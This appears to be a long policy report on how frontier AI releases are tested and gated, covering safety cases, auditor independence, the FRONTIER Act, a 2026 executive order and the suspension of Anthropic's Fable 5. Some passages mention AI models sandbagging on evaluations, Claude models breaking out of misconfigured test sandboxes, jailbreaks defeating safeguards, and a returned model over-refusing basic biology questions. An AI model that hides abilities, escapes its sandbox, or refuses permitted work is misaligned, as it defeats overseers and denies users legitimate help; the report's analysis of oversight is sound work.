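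The case should also name a finding that would reverse the decision. In the example of the novice and the weapon, the developer could commit to withdrawing the model's help with biology if any later trial found an increase of 20 points or more. The commitment would have to specify who can run such a trial and how soon the developer must act on the result. Otherwise, the developer could dispute every unfavorable trial until the model was obsolete.

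In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (July 2026), Soni builds similar conditions into software that runs AI agents and lets them change their own rules. The developer writes the tests for each new capability before building it, and reruns all the earlier tests after every change. An agent can propose changes but can't edit the tests those changes must pass. A change that makes a rule stricter can take effect automatically if it passes, but one that loosens a rule always needs a person's approval.

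Soni's central rule is that no action can affect the outside world unless a control program has approved that particular one. To check this rule, Soni built a simplified model of the software with 291 possible states and had a checking program examine all of them. Soni then broke the model on purpose, for example by letting an action bypass the control program, and required the checker to detect the fault. It found the bypass in four steps. This test guards against a checker that passes everything because of its own bug.

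Operators of release gates for frontier models could use the same idea. Before relying on a gate, its operator could submit models in which researchers had deliberately planted dangerous abilities or habits, without telling the testers which models these were. If those models passed, the operator would know not to trust the gate's other passes. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues suggests that this would be a hard test for the gate.

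Soni's evidence is limited. He alone tested and graded his own software. The exhaustive checks cover small models of it and leave out the learned component that scores how risky an action is. They can establish that every action goes through the control program, but not that the program makes good decisions.

### What a proof can certify

For some software, a proof can replace testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years, so most projects never attempted them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

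The proofs cover 239 small programs that developers use to feed test inputs to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A separate program checks each step of the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

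People have to trust the specification, which is the precise statement of what the proof shows and what it assumes. These proofs assume a simplified version of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They also don't show whether a library does its job, such as decoding an image correctly.

Engineers can define a crash exactly in terms of what the machine does, but nobody has a comparable definition of "helps a novice build a weapon". Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, which materials they have and what they plan to do, and none of that is in the model. A developer could specify that a model must never produce a particular passage of text, but even a correct proof of this would be nearly useless, because the model could give the same instructions in other words.

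The size of large models is another obstacle. For machines such as driverless cars and drones, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the parts that people can specify and check independently. A foundation model would help the machine interpret its surroundings and plan, but would not control it directly. A monitor would watch the learned controller and switch to a simpler, verified one if it detected unsafe behaviour. Engineers would prove properties of the simpler parts and the connections between them, and test the rest. The paper sets out a research agenda and is some way from a working certification scheme.

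A certifier could take the same approach with an AI agent by asking for proofs about its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs), permissions and activity log. A proof that a sandbox has no route to the internet targets the kind of configuration error that let Claude models break into real systems during tests. Such a proof would have helped only if it described the sandbox as people had actually set it up.

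For a chatbot, the provable parts of the system matter less. If a user asks for dangerous instructions and the model writes them, the harm comes through the model's replies, the one channel the system is supposed to keep open. Even if a proof covers everything around the model, the developer still has to rely on tests of ability and safeguards for that risk.

### The objection that safety cases are advocacy

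The developer usually writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model. It chooses the claims, the evidence and the wording, and a long document with numbered claims can make a weak argument look rigorous. Even honest authors tend to look harder for support than for problems. When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. The survey had so few respondents that even one answer mattered, and a reader of the summary could not have spotted the error.

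One response to the developer's bias is to pay reviewers to attack the case for release. They would have to submit the best argument they could find against release, and their fee would not depend on the outcome. The decider would have to answer each objection in writing before approving anything. The developer still wouldn't be neutral, but the decider would also hear from someone whose job is to find flaws in the case.

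But reviewers' access limits how well they can attack a case. The examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring were in the internal report but not the public one. METR also saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write, so it could more easily criticise the company's reasoning than discover something the company had left out or never noticed.

Cotra would go further. She thinks outside investigators should spend less effort on proving or disproving the claims in a structured safety case and more on forming and testing their own hypotheses about the risk. They should also publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. This would be a better use of reviewers' time when nobody yet knows which claims a complete case should contain, as with the risk of losing control of AI. A gate still needs a definite claim to accept or reject, so the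 safety case can stay, but reviewers should be free to look outside it. In the weapon example, a reviewer found the problem by looking at the product, and would have missed it by checking only the arithmetic of the first trial.

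## Who tests, who pays and who checks the testers

A reviewer who finds a flaw in the case for release can cost the developer months of sales. Whether the reviewer reports the flaw may depend on who chose the reviewer and who will pay for the next review.

### Four arrangements

A developer can test its own model or hire a firm to do it. A government body or a standards body funded by the whole industry can also run the tests.

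| | Developer's own staff | Firm hired by the developer | Government body | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The developer | The government | The body |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | Taxpayers | All member companies |
| Access to the model and records | Full, if managers allow it | What the contract grants | What the law requires or the developer offers | What the membership rules require |
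| Who sees the result | Managers, who decide what to publish | The developer, and others if the contract allows | Officials, often in confidence | The body and any government supervisor |
| What happens if the tester is wrong | The developer may face lawsuits and lose customers | The firm may lose its reputation or licence | Officials may face political criticism | The supervisor may order changes |

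Many releases use more than one of these arrangements. For example, OpenAI did most of Astra's testing itself and also used trials by Irregular. A developer's own staff know the model best and can start testing during training, but they report to managers who want to launch it.

A hired firm can disagree more freely, within the limits of its contract. If many contracts let the developer veto publication, as Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, the public will mostly see reviews that developers find acceptable.

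A government body doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it may depend on politicians. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were informally answering to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. (The article gives the centre's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Political pressure could wrongly help a favoured company's model through or hold up a rival's.

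### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make the audits more honest.

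Working with the regulator for two years, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
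- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the original readings matched these re-checks.

Under the old arrangement, many auditors recorded emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. Auditors overall reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the main problem was their incentives, rather than a lack of skill or a few dishonest firms.

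The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment without re-checks, for instance, might have let auditors collect the fee without doing the work.

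### What AI could borrow from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. A government could charge developers a fee and pay the testers itself, so that no tester would lose income by reporting bad news.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier models, because few organisations can test them. If only three qualify, a developer will meet all of them within a few years and may try to stay on good terms with each. A regulator could still choose the tester, so that the developer could not replace a strict one.

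Re-checks are easier for AI in one way, because a second tester can run exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the results are harder to interpret. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, so a large gap between two readings suggested a false report, whereas two careful reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

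For the same reason, it would be hard to pay AI testers for accuracy. A regulator would need cases with a known answer, such as models with planted abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that even skilled testers misjudge many of these, so pay should depend on a large number of cases, or it will mostly reward luck.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system. It did so as a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before sale. Under the EU's AI law, notified bodies also assess some AI systems.

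PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which checked the company's procedures and design documents. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying the wrong silicone. PIP staff hid the industrial gel before the visits, and the fraud continued until French inspectors uncovered it in 2010.

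A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, argued that PIP had deceived it too, and courts disagreed about what it owed the patients. The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. It left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

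In 2013, the European Commission called on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and the EU's 2017 medical device law requires at least one every five years.

An AI assessor that reads only a developer's safety framework is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. It can confirm that good procedures exist on paper while the company serves customers a different model or lets a filter stop working. To catch this, the assessor needs unannounced access to operating records and to the model that customers use.

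### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but US law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

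A US House committee investigation published in September 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the slow response, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

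Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the final version, so the agency was judging part of the aircraft from an outdated description. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees to whom it delegates work, and managers who interfere with those employees can face penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

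Some delegation is hard to avoid when the manufacturer employs most of the experts, as AI developers also do. But the FAA had the power to take delegated work back. An AI developer that runs its own gate has no such supervisor unless the law provides one, and its safety staff have even less protection than Boeing's delegated employees do now.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a market of private assessors. These independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed by the government, would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds.

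The bill grew out of a discussion draft published in June. Under that draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification. The July bill gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the whole scheme relies on this official, whose office the bill creates in one line of its definitions.

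In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to change the bill further by adding rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the introduced text as the latest version, with the bill pending in committee.

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its planned tests and methods for approval. Once hired, it would have these powers and duties:

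- **Access.** The developer must provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request. It can set reasonable security rules, but the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see.
- **Reports.** The IVO must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.
- **Corrections.** The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
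- **New evidence.** If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.
- **Publication.** The developer must publish each regular report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but officials can challenge the redactions.

Sending both copies at once improves on a private contract because the developer can't hide an unfavorable report. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

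An IVO would assess a company's safety measures continuously, but the bill doesn't require its approval before each release, so this system is not a certification gate. A developer could launch a model between two reports. The IVO's standard is also vague, since a model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, so a developer could dispute almost any unfavourable finding.

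### The objection about payment

The bill would let developers choose their IVOs and presumably pay them, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment. Critics of this model argue that an assessor will hesitate to fail a company that can hire someone else next year.

The bill would also require a yearly compliance audit for large developers, a wider group, and it treats these auditors more strictly than IVOs. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO checks whether the framework is adequate. The bill forbids any financial interest between the developer and the auditor and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. It doesn't ban such payment for IVOs, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest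 and funding.

A ban on payment by results would leave much of the problem in place, because the developer could pay the same fee whatever the auditor found, then choose a more lenient auditor the following year.

Fathom argues that competition among independent verification organisations (IVOs) would improve their methods, and that the scheme would hold them accountable for real-world outcomes. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a good reason to put problems in writing, although some might protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of.

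The threat of revocation is enough to deter leniency only if leniency would cost an IVO more, on average, than strictness. Suppose that strictness increases the IVO's chance of losing a client worth *V* by *q*, and that leniency creates a chance *p* of losing a licence worth *L*. Leniency is more profitable if *qV* is greater than *pL*. With invented figures of 20% for *q*, $30 million for *V*, 2% for *p* and $100 million for *L*, strictness costs $6 million on average and leniency costs $2 million. If the other figures stay the same, strictness becomes more profitable only when *p* rises above 6%.

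Catastrophes are rare, so waiting for one would keep *p* low, but re-checks could raise it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and a different IVO could do them. Ordering such assessments regularly and at random, which the bill allows but doesn't require, would come close to the re-checks in Gujarat.

Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be liable. A negligence claim like the one that succeeded against TÜV Rheinland in Paris would fail. Without some protection, though, firms might be reluctant to accept the work, because a single catastrophe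 could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would be a compromise.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry opposition to the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules. The July bill would stop states from imposing new verification duties for catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

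### Federal research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using assessors that take no money from developers. Its plan would strengthen the June 2026 executive order, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release a covered model to selected partners. The federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes.

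The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are private organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Because the agreements restrict outside work, the centres would gain nothing from a developer's success. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

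The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so they could probably start sooner than a new agency. Their independence is limited, however, because they get most of their income from the government, and the Defense Department is itself a customer for advanced AI. A centre might be reluctant to criticise a model its sponsor wanted to use or a threshold its sponsor had set. The plan would be stronger if the centres could publish an unclassified summary without their sponsor's approval.

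### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises US brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, and can fine or expel them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

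Under this model, the AI industry would fund the tests, so the body could offer higher salaries than a government agency usually can. It could also update its tests faster than Congress can change a law. Since every developer would pay into a common budget, none could punish an inspector by cancelling a contract.

FINRA's record shows that industry funding and government supervision don't guarantee good inspections. A committee of its own board reviewed its failure to stop Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud and reported in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005.

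AI would also be harder to regulate in this way. FINRA has thousands of members, while an equivalent for frontier AI might get most of its budget from five or six companies. If two of them objected to a test, they could threaten the body's finances or political support. They could also favour rules that they already meet and smaller rivals don't. A compulsory fee set by law and a board drawn mostly from outside the industry would reduce these risks. The government supervisor would also need enough expertise to recognise a weak test.

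### Auditors by 31 December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors without waiting for a law. The White House accord they signed in September 2026 contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published deadlines on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
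|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company rules for those controls and, as a goal only, have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five dated promises guarantees an auditor access to unreleased models, internal records or staff, or the right to publish its findings. Unless other terms cover these points, each company can negotiate them in its contract with its auditor. One auditor might examine a model's training records while another sees only a list of policies, and both companies would have met the accord's deadline.

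The timetable also has the companies hiring auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor that starts promptly may have no agreed standards to apply. Auditors could use the time to comment on the draft standards, but they would later have to judge rules they had helped to write.

The accord could still be useful because it may give several auditing firms experience inside the leading companies, which a later licensing scheme would need. Outsiders could judge its value better if each company published the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the limits on access and who controls publication.

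### Accreditation

Customers need some way to know whether an auditor is competent. One way is accreditation, in which an independent body checks whether a certifier or laboratory has the skills, methods and impartiality for a particular kind of work. The UK has a national accreditation body, UKAS, while several such bodies operate in the United States. Their assessors read a certifier's files, interview its staff and watch some of its audits. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements, rather than being checked by a single highest authority.

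International standards set the requirements at each level. For example, ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers firms that audit a company's system for managing AI. An auditor that meets ISO/IEC 42006 may be good at checking whether a developer reviews risks and keeps records, but unable to find out whether a model can help build a weapon.

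Accreditation is also weak evidence that any single certificate is sound. TÜV Rheinland was an established company with official approval, and the PIP fraud still went on for years. A supervisor can reduce this risk by repeating a sample of a certifier's assessments, instead of only checking that its procedures look sound.

The UK government considered these options in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025). Accreditation depends on agreed standards, and many standards for AI assurance are still immature, so the government chose to begin with the assessors themselves. It planned to bring together a group of experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and guidance on what information developers should share with them. Professional certification or registration could follow. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance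 methods.

A code of ethics and a register are weak protection against a client's influence, since clients influenced Gujarat's auditors even though those auditors were certified. But a code and a register could help customers tell trained assessors from firms that have only added "AI" to their list of services.

### The shortage of assessors

In 2024, the UK government counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, with roughly 12,600 employees, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Checking a recruitment tool for bias takes different skills from testing whether a frontier model can attack a hardened network. The second job needs people who understand model training and computer security, and AI developers compete to hire the same people.

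This shortage makes independence harder. Many of the best-qualified assessors have worked for a developer, own its shares or hope to work there later. Banning all such ties would exclude much of the available talent, but without any rule people could review their former teams. A reasonable compromise would require assessors to sell their shares, bar them from assessing recent employers and make them wait before joining a company they have assessed.

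The FRONTIER Act takes account of the shortage in two ways. An IVO could subcontract specialised work while staying responsible for the result, and the duty to hire an IVO would start at least a year after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. But subcontracting could weaken the system if several IVOs used the same specialist laboratory, because their reports would appear independent but could all miss the same danger.

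Even if private firms do most of the testing, governments need experts to license those firms and repeat some of their work. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 fiscal year. That is a thousandth of what a developer would have to spend on AI to come under the IVO rules. At the prices Bhardwaj gives for complex agents, $10 million would pay for at most 2 million test runs, with nothing left for staff. In 2023, the UK provided an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI.

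A public tester with a small budget can re-check a random sample of assessments instead of repeating them all. In Gujarat, such re-checks were part of a package of changes that made auditors far more honest. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, a government team could choose two of the ten at random, without warning, and repeat those assessments in full. Each report would then have a one-in-five chance of being re-checked.

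## Who can block a release in the United States

Testers can report that a model is dangerous, but they can't stop its release. In the United States, the company that built the model usually decides whether to release it. In June 2026, however, the federal government forced a model off the market three days after launch, and Congress is now considering bills that would create a regular procedure for using this power.

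### Release rules that companies write

Anthropic and Google have published frameworks that work much like OpenAI's. A model that reaches a danger threshold needs stronger safeguards before release.

Under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, no one outside the company has a vote on whether to release a model. At OpenAI, leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, as it did for Astra. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, and a model that has reached one can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and inform the board.

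The companies can also change their rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

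This argument has some merit, because if a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, a pause prevents only a month of harm. But the same reasoning could excuse a company from almost any safeguard that takes time or money. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it judges how careless its competitors are and would benefit from a looser rule.

OpenAI and Google also make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and announce the adjustment, and it must still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google wrote that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A company's own gate is therefore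 likely to weaken as competition increases, although OpenAI's two-week halt to some training in 2026 shows that a developer will sometimes slow down anyway.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. A developer can loosen its framework and still comply if it publishes its reasons. The state can seek fines for violations but can't block a release.

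### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It set up a federal review of models before release, which covers only the danger of hacking. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.

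The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
- It can work with officials to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

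A separate provision creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

This design is incomplete as a gate. The threshold identifies models that are good at hacking, but the order sets no criterion for deciding whether such a model is safe enough to release and no penalty for releasing it. The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives companies no way to appeal a designation and creates no rights enforceable in court.

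The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, and the public has no chance to comment on it. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train on published test questions and attackers could learn from them which targets worry the government. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, the appeal route and the general standard.

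### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure models' offensive hacking abilities and that the government invites developers to take part but does not require them to.

Officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it. The organisations argued that secrecy favours the largest developers and keeps everyone else from knowing what the framework contains.

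*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. Critics alleged that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. The allegation concerns what secrecy makes possible and is not evidence of corruption, but the administration will struggle to refute it while the rules stay hidden.

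The results are also becoming harder to see. In June, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government used a different power to take Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model for the general public, out of service. The directive also covered its more powerful counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives most of the dates.

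| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide |
| 12 June | The government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 |

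The directive was an export control, a power the government normally uses to keep foreigners from getting sensitive technology. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic blocked all users to make sure it complied, so the directive had the effect of a complete recall.

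The government cited national security. Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and Amazon and other companies had warned officials that jailbreaks could defeat the models' safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so its motives are hard to judge. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", Engadget reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

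Anthropic disputed that Fable 5 posed a special danger, though it had an interest in getting the model back on the market. It said any sufficiently capable model, including its own earlier Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerability and produce an attack. If so, attackers could still get most of what the suspension took away by using other models. Independent testers could check this by giving Amazon's prompts to Opus 4.8 and to competitors' models.

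Anthropic's later conduct fits either account. It added safeguards that block some hacking queries and send them to Opus 4.8 instead. A company would do this if the danger were real, but it might also do it to get its product back. Using Opus 4.8 is slightly at odds with Anthropic's argument, since it improves safety only if Opus is less useful to attackers. But Opus could match Fable on one vulnerability and still be weaker in general.

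According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that, with the new safeguards, the returned model censored basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. Anthropic promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

### How the suspension compares with a gate

A certification gate comes before release, so the June directive was, strictly speaking, a recall. It can still be compared with the five parts of a gate.

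A warning from another company triggered the order. A similar flaw in a different model would have gone unnoticed unless someone had reported it to the right officials. The government had at least Amazon's demonstration as evidence, which could show that an attack was possible but not how Fable 5 compared with its competitors. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the government issued the order without a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was riskier than other models.

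The criterion is the weakest part. According to Sexton, the administration did not explain its decision or describe the changes that had made the model safe. So Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would satisfy officials, and other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

It was much clearer who made the decision and what the consequence was. The Commerce Department issued the directive, and Anthropic shut down both models the same day, which is faster than most certification schemes can act.

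The return of the models looked more like a gate, because access widened in stages and on conditions. Around 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, and the public got Fable 5 after Anthropic had added safeguards. But nobody outside the talks could check whether Anthropic had met a fixed standard or simply reached an agreement.

### Whether taking part is voluntary

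The executive order makes the tests voluntary, but several observers doubt that developers can refuse in practice. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July "government-mandated". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Ropes & Gray expects subtler pressure, because if most large developers take part, customers, investors and courts may come to treat the tests as a normal standard of care, and a company that stays out could look careless.

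Other evidence suggests that the tests are voluntary. The order has no penalty for refusing, and its disclaimer would help a company that challenged an attempt to treat the tests as compulsory. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, complains that developers can withdraw from the current system at any time. The Fable 5 directive is weaker evidence that testing is compulsory than it may appear, because the government relied on export controls and acted on a reported jailbreak, not a refusal to submit the model for testing.

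Taking part in safety tests may do little to protect a developer from a government order. By Sexton's account, the officials who received the warning about Fable 5 had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. A developer could therefore cooperate with one part of the government and still receive an order from another. Declining the tests is legal, but a developer that does so can't be sure how officials will react to its release. If a developer refused early access, released a highly capable model and faced no consequences, that would be stronger evidence that the tests are voluntary in practice.

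### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement with a legal procedure. On 2 December 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text for the SAFE AI Act, according to a Beyer press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day in a release carried by the same service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

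All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the proposals, based mainly on the account by Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A planned release | A planned release or in-house deployment | A danger that justifies intervention |
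| Who gathers evidence | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Criterion | Approval under a licensing system | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power over release | The government must approve it | The Commerce Secretary can block it | The government can block it |
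| If the government does nothing | The release waits | A model that meets the standards can go ahead | The release can go ahead |

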